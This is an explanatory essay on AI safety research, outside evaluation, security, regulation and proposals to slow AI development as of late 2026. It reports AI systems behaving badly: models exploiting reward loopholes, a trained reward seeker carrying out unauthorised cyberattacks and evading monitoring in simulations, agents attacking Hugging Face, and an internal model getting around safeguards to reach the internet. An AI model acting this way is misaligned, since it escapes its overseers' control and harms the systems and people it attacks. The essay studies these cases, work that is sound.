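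Other tests of inoculation have produced conflicting results. Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit. *Countdown-Code* (2026) examines the simpler question of whether the cheating itself persists. Two small open-weight models cheated nearly every time when a line in the prompt pointed to the loophole, and hardly ever once the researchers removed the line.

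More worryingly, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculated models behaved well on the usual tests, but prompts that resembled the inoculation line could bring the bad behavior back, even if those prompts were innocent or meant the exact opposite. The effect was weaker but still present when the models trained on their own outputs, which is closer to what AI companies do.

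Diluting bad training data with good data hid misbehavior in the same way. After training on data that was 20% insecure computer code, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate was 22.3% when Dubiński and colleagues asked for the answers in a format that resembled code.

Inoculation could suit far more capable systems in one respect, because the developer only has to give permission in advance and doesn't have to catch every trick. But the developer would still need to know that nothing the system encountered in use would set off the hidden behavior, and a superintelligence would meet more kinds of prompt than any tester could write.

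It would also still cheat, and cheating alone can be dangerous. In August, Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker* described a large model trained on 80 real training tasks known to be open to cheating. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tried to evade monitoring to get its reward, although the researchers found no sign that it sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have had a similarly minor goal.

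### Giving a team someone responsible

Companies increasingly use agents in teams, and a team can behave worse than any of its members would alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either a single agent wrote the program, or a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents.

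The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the other 73, the average would be at least $1,445. The agents had to decide how far to prioritize safety over cost.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the two weakest. More capable models didn't make teams less safe on every task, though. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how the next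 team will behave by testing one agent, or one team on one task.

Much of the sepsis gap arose because each programmer looked after its own part, as people often do, and fewer teams tested the whole program, noticed the danger or tried to fix it. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for those three steps, 84% of the gap disappeared. The same steps explained less of the gap on the recommender.

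Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Teams did best when one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change anyone's work, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements first. With these changes, every model's teams matched a single agent on the sepsis task. On the recommender, the changes closed most of the gap, but one model's teams were still 8 points behind.

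Companies could easily use this remedy now, but it assumes that agents would behave well if they took responsibility. The July agents had no trouble working together to organise an attack. If a team of superintelligent agents shared a bad aim, a safety lead drawn from the same model would probably share it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so their result may not hold even for other companies' present agents.

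### Proofs that don't depend on trust

Another approach is to strengthen the software that an AI system might attack. In formal verification, someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, and a computer checks every step. If the proof is correct, the property holds for every input it covers, including ones that no tester would think of.

The difficulty in proving software correct has always been the labour. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Verifying CompCert, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run, took about 3 person-years. If AI systems write the proofs, people can verify far more software. A proof might show, for example, that no input up to a set size can make a program crash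 with a memory error.

Formal proof has the best chance of any measure in this section of working unchanged against a superintelligence, because even a more intelligent attacker can't find an input that violates a true theorem. People also don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because a much simpler program checks it.

They still have to trust that checker, the hardware, and their own statement of what the software should do. Nobody can yet prove that an AI system is aligned, because there is no precise mathematical statement of "does what its designers intend." A proof about one piece of software also doesn't stop attackers from getting in by other means. The July agents used exposed login credentials they had found, and valid credentials work even when the software has no bugs.

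## What can outside evaluators, security teams and lawmakers do now?

A company can skip any of these methods or misread the results, and people outside may never find out. Outside evaluators try to catch both problems, and they can start before anyone knows how to align a superintelligence. What they learn depends on what the company lets them see.

### How an outside evaluation works

Anyone can test a public model by paying for it and sending it prompts. An evaluator working with the model's developer may also test it before release, read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and examine internal records. In May 2026 METR published a report that drew on this kind of access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

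METR sorted its findings into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful things an AI agent could do, motive is why it might try, and opportunity is whether the company's defences would let it succeed. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence was made public.

An evaluator can make the most convincing case that a model is safe when the model lacks the ability to cause harm. If it fails at every step of a cyberattack, its motives hardly matter. As models improve, this argument gets weaker and the tests behind it become less informative. Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, its score gives only a lower bound on its ability. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder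 to measure.

Evaluators can also review a company's own argument that its model is safe. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). A reviewer with both drafts can check whether the redactions would mislead the public.

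A critical outside review doesn't stop a company from releasing a model. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked that AI could speed up research greatly before fully automating it.

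METR expected Anthropic to revise the report but nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested the model couldn't do such research and nobody had publicly reported otherwise. The lack of public reports is useful evidence about a model that people have used for months, but it comes too late to help decide whether to release the model. For a model that a company uses only internally, there may be no public reports at all.

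### What embedded evaluators add

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company continuously, with access like an employee's. Other reviewers usually see only what the company chooses to hand over, after it has made most of its decisions. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to having embedded evaluators as the first step in a plan to slow AI progress. They are supposed to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them.

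Access to training matters because evaluators can't always tell from the finished model how its behavior developed. For example, an evaluator who saw only the released version of o3 would see good behavior in the log-falsifying scenario, but not the earlier versions that give reason to doubt that behavior.

METR's team began work at Anthropic in October. Six people received desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive details. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wants evaluators who own no shares in the company they assess and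 don't depend on it financially or operationally.

Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The comparison is accurate about where the evaluators work, but not about their powers. American bank supervisors have a legal right to see a bank's records, and their agencies can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its managers. METR has none of these powers, though it can publish an unfavourable report.

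Supervisors don't always use their legal powers in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR began its most detailed study of an AI company before its embedded team arrived. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of any speed-up was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen staff interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

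The evaluators saw test scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, figures for computing power and forecasts for a future model. They didn't test the unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that they never asked to, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that a program or another model can grade. Part of the evidence was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025.

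| What METR estimated | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Overall rate of improvement, compared with the earlier period | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| Rise in the index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the speed-up due to AI | About 80%, a subjective guess |

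The index alone is not conclusive, because if the true figure is 1.1 times, there is almost no speed-up to explain. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before late 2025, making the later rise look steeper. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but it thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight, which is sensible because a researcher who writes experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for them to run.

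What happens next may depend on whether faster AI development produces AI that speeds up development further. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the evaluators found no shortage of data or computing power clearly holding Anthropic back. AI could not yet contribute much by itself to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

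METR also checked the risk report that Anthropic published in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the models available in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

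The difference between 1.97 and 2 is numerically trivial, but it matters because Anthropic had attached a safety threshold to this kind of acceleration, and a reader of the public report would have thought the company was further from that threshold. METR had criticised Anthropic in February for overlooking this possibility.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had a right to reveal that Anthropic had made cuts and whether they affected its findings, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

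Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. A description of exactly how a company doubled its speed would be useful to every rival, and the danger being assessed is that AI progress is too fast. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping such details secret, and it decided what to cut. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get the report and supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company, so that a government body could read the evidence without giving it to competitors.

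### Who chooses the examiner

Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this makes comparing METR to bank supervisors badly misleading. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a building that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

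Gyges also objects that METR accepts free use of AI models, which is worth a great deal of money. And METR received $10 million through a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Six evaluators can't watch everything that thousands of people and many more AI agents are doing.

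As a partial answer, Ajeya Cotra of METR proposes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, that evaluators publish their evidence and methods. Other scientists could then see which evaluators are competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra also thinks it is too early to talk mainly of "verifying" safety claims, because companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove and nobody has a settled way of measuring whether an AI system might try to escape control. Cotra therefore thinks evaluators should produce evidence that other people can use.

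The November assessment partly supports both sides. METR said that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, which an evaluator that was only protecting its friends probably wouldn't have done. But Cotra's safeguard depends on publishing the evidence, and Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that mattered. METR's honesty doesn't solve this problem, because a less careful company could choose a less careful evaluator and redact just as much.

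Bank supervision avoids some of this difficulty because supervisors keep most of their findings confidential but can act on them. AI companies could likewise show everything to a government-appointed examiner. According to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, those three companies agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, assess early versions of their models before public release. This is a step in that direction, but the agreement is voluntary, and testing an early version reveals less about how a company trains its models than working inside the company would.

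### Keeping the weights from being stolen

Evaluators base their conclusions about a closed model on the assumption that the developer still controls it. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards, where evaluators and monitors can't see it. If the leading company plans to use its lead to slow down and work on safety, a theft can also suddenly erase that lead.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, described five levels of security by the attackers that each should be able to resist:

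| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a modest effort |
| 3 | Criminal organisations and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

AI companies publish little about how well they would withstand an attack, understandably, because that would help attackers. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers. It did not claim to stop a state that specifically targeted it, or a sophisticated insider with access to the systems that handle the weights. This protection is close to level 3, but weaker against insiders. RAND's researchers thought level 5 was out of reach for any company at the time and would take years of work with help from national security agencies.

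More capable AI makes these levels harder to maintain, because a criminal group with a strong hacking model may be able to carry out attacks that once required a state. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that the attacker may be the model itself. Developers therefore have to guard against both people breaking in and their own agents getting out. This is one reason METR has tried to defeat the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their agents.

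Some of the best defences against theft of a model's weights are simple. A company can keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them and require two people to approve each request for access. It can also limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. If the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy them, even if nothing else used the connection, which gives the security team time to notice.

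Stronger protection costs more. Hardware that shields the weights while a model runs would help even if an attacker controlled the surrounding software, but the specialists whom Gekker and colleagues surveyed rated it as important and very expensive. Resisting attacks by a state would probably also mean vetting staff and isolating networks, which slows research. A company that does this alone slows down relative to its rivals, so there is a good case for governments to require these protections of every company and pay part of the cost.

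Each new evaluator with deep access gives attackers another target. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and used up a large amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to get internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

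### What is binding in December 2026

For the most part, the companies that agreed to these evaluations could have refused. California and the European Union have binding laws on frontier models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general.

| | What developers must or should do | Who enforces it | What it omits |
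| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models and serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | The state attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Compulsory outside audits; any power to approve or block a model |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the weights | The European Commission, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Approval before release; clear coverage of models a company uses only internally |
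| White House Accord | Form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and set internal controls | Nobody | Penalties; a date for auditors to finish |

SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish frameworks explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, use outside evaluators and protect unreleased weights. They must also send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, which product launches don't reveal.

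A developer can comply with SB 53 without hiring an outside evaluator, provided it explains its approach. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 also requires developers to report theft of weights or loss of control only if it leads to death or injury. They must separately report a model that deceives them in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. An attack like the one in July, which injured nobody, might be reportable only under that category.

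The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties that apply to such models. It can request information, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and, if necessary, order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Appointing independent experts is the closest existing answer to Gyges's complaint, because the company doesn't choose them. The fines can also be much larger than California's, since they can reach 3% of annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

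Companies can show they comply with the EU rules by following a code of practice that generally calls for independent outside evaluation. Signing is optional, and Meta declined in 2025. The rules mostly concern models that companies put on the European market, so they are poorly suited to dangers that could arise during training or from a model that only the company's own researchers use.

The Accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3 its signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to a schedule with the administration's AI task force. By December 31 each company will form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. Each company will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then, according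 to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report.

The controls are supposed to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as the July agents did. But each company writes its own minimum standards and hires its own auditor. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

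Lawmakers could close several of these gaps without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. They could give evaluators a legal right of access, have a public body assign them to developers, and pay them from a fee on all large developers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now wants legislation to require risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also have to specify what happens after a bad report to give evaluators more authority than METR has at Anthropic. For example, it could set a deadline for fixing the problem and let a regulator stop the company from training or using the model if it misses that deadline.

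## Can AI development be slowed, and would that reduce the danger?

Faster AI progress leaves evaluators, security teams and lawmakers less time to do their work. A growing number of people, now including the heads of several AI companies, therefore want AI development to slow down. They disagree about how much should stop and for how long, though people often call every proposal a "pause".

| Proposal | What it would forbid | When it would end |
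| --- | --- | --- |
| Halt | Building any AI more capable than today's | Perhaps not for decades |
| Conditional pause | Training models above a set level | On a set date, or when developers meet a condition |
| Ban on superintelligence | Work aimed at superintelligence, but not all better AI | When scientists and the public are satisfied |
| Pacing | Improving AI faster than safety work can keep up | No set end, because development never stops |

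The best-known call for a pause is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published in March 2023. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory stopped, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

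Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt the development of advanced AI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes their proposal as a global ban on advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms, under a treaty with no end date. Bostrom adds that even they seem to want superintelligence eventually, with a team of genetically engineered "supergeniuses" to help the world through it. In 2025, researchers at their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations. That is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

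The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is narrower. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Its signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *For Strategic Partners*, a list of policies from the campaign group ControlAI, includes a similar prohibition until adequate security measures and international agreements are in place.

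In practice, a ban on superintelligence might differ little from a halt. Nobody knows which training run would produce a superintelligence, so an effective law would also have to restrict whatever comes just before it. ControlAI's examples of these "precursors" include large concentrations of computing power and AIs that develop other AIs autonomously. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research in August, though under human supervision, so a strict law might affect work that companies are already doing.

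### Amodei's plan

Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he doesn't want people to lose its benefits. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He instead wants pacing, which means limiting how fast AI improves so that safety work can keep up.

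In September, Amodei set out three steps that don't have to happen strictly in order. Companies would let in embedded evaluators so that outsiders could check any promise to slow down. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law hinders such agreements. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

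His second essay, published on November 30, turns this into five principles for an American law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains what they would require of companies at or near the frontier:

1. Assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Submit to tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a model's release or its internal training.
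3. Let in embedded evaluators.
4. Wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Hold back from training or deploying more capable models until safety and security have improved to match.

The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. With a 60-day wait, a company could produce at most six generations of self-improving models a year, even if building each one took no time.

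The wait delays progress more when the new model is better at research. Suppose it would let researchers work twice as fast as the old one. During a 60-day wait, they can still use the old model to do work that would have taken 30 days with the new one, so the rule delays them by 30 days. If the new model would make them ten times as fast, the delay is 54 days, and if it would make them only 10% faster, the delay is five or six. The rule therefore slows companies down most when self-improvement is fastest, which is when people would most want it to.

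The difficulty is deciding when the rule applies. A company might avoid the rule by giving its researchers a series of slightly better models, none "significantly" more capable than the last. Safety research would presumably be exempt, as it is under Anthropic's own rule, and companies could describe a lot of research as safety research; reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, would have qualified.

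Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, although its CEO, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, links the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if people are six generations of Claude away from losing control, waiting 14 days each time adds up to 84 days. The real delay would be shorter, because this figure assumes that no progress happens during the waits. On the same assumption, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months.

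Anthropic gives up more in other parts of its plan. It postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to at least January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. OpenAI also held back the training of its most powerful models after one of its internal models got around security safeguards in September to reach the internet without permission, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

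### Who sets the pace

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who head Anthropic's main rivals, welcomed the September essay, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Altman promised that OpenAI would also take embedded evaluators. Hassabis said that "the direction is correct" but that parts of the plan needed another look. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, and Parekh reports that Washington called the whole thing a hoax.

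None of these men committed his company to a particular speed. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went furthest on November 30, when they proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, to be revised over time. Constantin notes that Hassabis's company credited self-improvement for the gains in its latest Gemini models a day before Amodei asked Congress to restrain self-improvement.

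Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, argues that the industry shouldn't set its own pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere but says that each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone selling the company's shares to the public. Karpf would rather regulators enforce the law more aggressively and make companies pay for the harm their products do.

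The second essay answers some of this. Its second principle would let people outside the company stop a model, which goes beyond self-regulation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. But these are only proposals, and until Congress passes a law, Anthropic decides how long it waits and what counts as a reason to stop waiting.

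### What a slowdown would need

The leading companies would have to slow down together, or at least not race ahead when one of them does. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A company that slows by more than its lead stops being the leader. So far the companies have issued public statements and separately carried out a few delays, but they have no common limit.

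AI companies may not be free to agree on a slowdown. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and an agreement to improve their products more slowly might count as such a restriction. On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's company. The subscribers allege that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

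Praising the same essay is weak evidence that the companies made a deal, and American courts generally require more than similar behavior by rivals. Still, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep their clients out of any meeting about delaying models. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust*, which the US Chamber of Commerce published in November, most of the antitrust experts who answered the question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that set the same limit on the pace of development for every company would largely avoid the problem, because the companies wouldn't need to agree on one themselves.

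American law can't slow AI development in China. China's foreign ministry called the September proposals "fearmongering" and said the country had no plans to slow down. But White reports that the head of China's security ministry warned the same month that AI could threaten the Communist Party. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline on which the United States and China would report AI incidents to each other. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, but it wouldn't oblige either to slow down.

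Britain wants to go a little further. On November 30 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said it would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use among the compact's subjects. The compact is only a proposal so far, and the list doesn't include a limit on the speed of development.

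Amodei wants to negotiate with China while restricting its access to advanced chips. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power partly because of such restrictions, and a longer lead would give American companies more room to slow down. But the restrictions may make an agreement harder to reach, because China has a reason to refuse a slowdown that would preserve America's lead.

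Each country would also want proof that the other had slowed down. Few companies can make the specialised chips that frontier models need, so governments could track the chips from the factory to the data centre. Large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty depends on tracking chips and checking how people use them. Neither country has agreed to such inspections.

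One of the bills Amodei supports, the Chip Security Act, would require exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. This would help track those chips, but not the ones China makes itself. Better algorithms are a longer-term problem, because they let developers get the same capability from fewer chips, and a few hundred chips are much easier to hide than a hundred thousand.

A halt to AI development would be easier to verify than a limit on its pace. An inspector can see that a data centre is idle. To enforce a 60-day wait, an inspector has to know whether researchers asked a model to look for security holes or to improve its successor. That requires working inside the company with access to its records. American companies are starting to admit such inspectors, but it is hard to imagine China or the United States admitting inspectors from the other.

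### What the extra time is worth

If AI companies are about a year from a superhuman AI researcher, as some forecasters think, halving the speed of development would add about another year. Amodei would use it to work on interpretability, improve security, and build models whose alignment people have more reason to trust. On a smaller scale, Anthropic's six-week delay helped the company move people to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count is Anthropic's own and doesn't show how many of the issues were serious, but without the delay the company would have done this work later or not at all.

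Delay also has a downside. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases or ageing that superintelligence might cure. He tries to weigh those lives against the danger, counting only the interests of people alive today and assuming that they have 40 years left on average. In his model, if superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, so people live about 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once.

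Suppose first that people must either launch superintelligence immediately or never. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. But people can also wait while researchers make the launch safer. In Bostrom's simplest model of waiting, the best delay in years is

(1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

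Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch (1/40) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400).

If the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105 and the best delay is about 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19%. About 21% of the people alive today have died, but the average person's chance of living through a successful launch has risen from 50% to 64%. Another year of waiting would remove about two more percentage points of risk, but deaths from ordinary causes would cancel the gain. If the risk today is 20%, the best delay is only eight months, and if it is below about 19%, in the model, it is best to launch at once.

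In an earlier post, Häggström called the paper an argument for accelerating AI, which he found abhorrent. It is one for readers who think the risk is low, but for those who put the risk at 50%, Bostrom's formula gives a far longer delay than any Amodei has proposed.

A bigger weakness is that the model leaves out people not yet born. Bostrom did this deliberately, and when he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he warned that anyone looking for the best date overall would need to consider other important factors. Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, so people who count those generations should accept a longer wait. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay then tends to help if the risk from AI is high compared with all other threats to humanity's survival, some of which superintelligence could reduce.

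The difference can be large. Suppose those other threats have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and the risk from AI again starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Someone who cared only about whether humanity survived would wait about 38 years, until the risk from AI was just under 1%.

Both calculations assume that someone controls the launch date, but in a race nobody does. For example, a careful company might be ready to launch with a 20% risk of catastrophe, while a careless rival, three months behind, would launch with a 40% risk. If the careful company delays by two months and reduces its risk to 18%, everyone is safer. If it delays by four months, the rival launches first and the risk is 40%. Anything that helps the rival catch up, including openness, reduces how long the careful company can delay before the rival launches first.

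Some people think a leading company should stop anyway. Häggström supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", on the principle that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Supporters hope that stopping would also change other people's minds. If one of the most valuable AI companies gave up its frontier work out of fear, governments would find it hard to ignore. Nobody has tried this, so we can only guess how large the effect would be, and the company would almost certainly lose its lead. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's present strategy may encourage rivals to copy its safety practices, but that the company's success also encourages them to build superintelligence faster.

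A badly designed pause could make things worse even if everyone joined. Bostrom warns that if a government exempts national security from a pause, AI work may move into secret military projects. If companies keep buying chips and improving algorithms during the pause, AI may advance suddenly when it ends. And if the pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it.

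Partly for this last reason, Bostrom would move quickly until a system capable of superintelligence exists, then pause before deploying it widely. During the pause, researchers could study the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and use its abilities in their work. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and diminishing returns after that. In many of his scenarios, the best length for this pause is between a few months and a few years.

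That advice depends on people recognising the moment early enough and still being able to stop. A system could be dangerous inside the company before anyone deploys it, as OpenAI's agents were in July. A lead of a few months also wouldn't cover a year-long pause, so American companies would need one another's cooperation and probably China's. If governments don't start negotiating over chip tracking and inspections until such a system exists, the negotiations could easily take up the whole pause.

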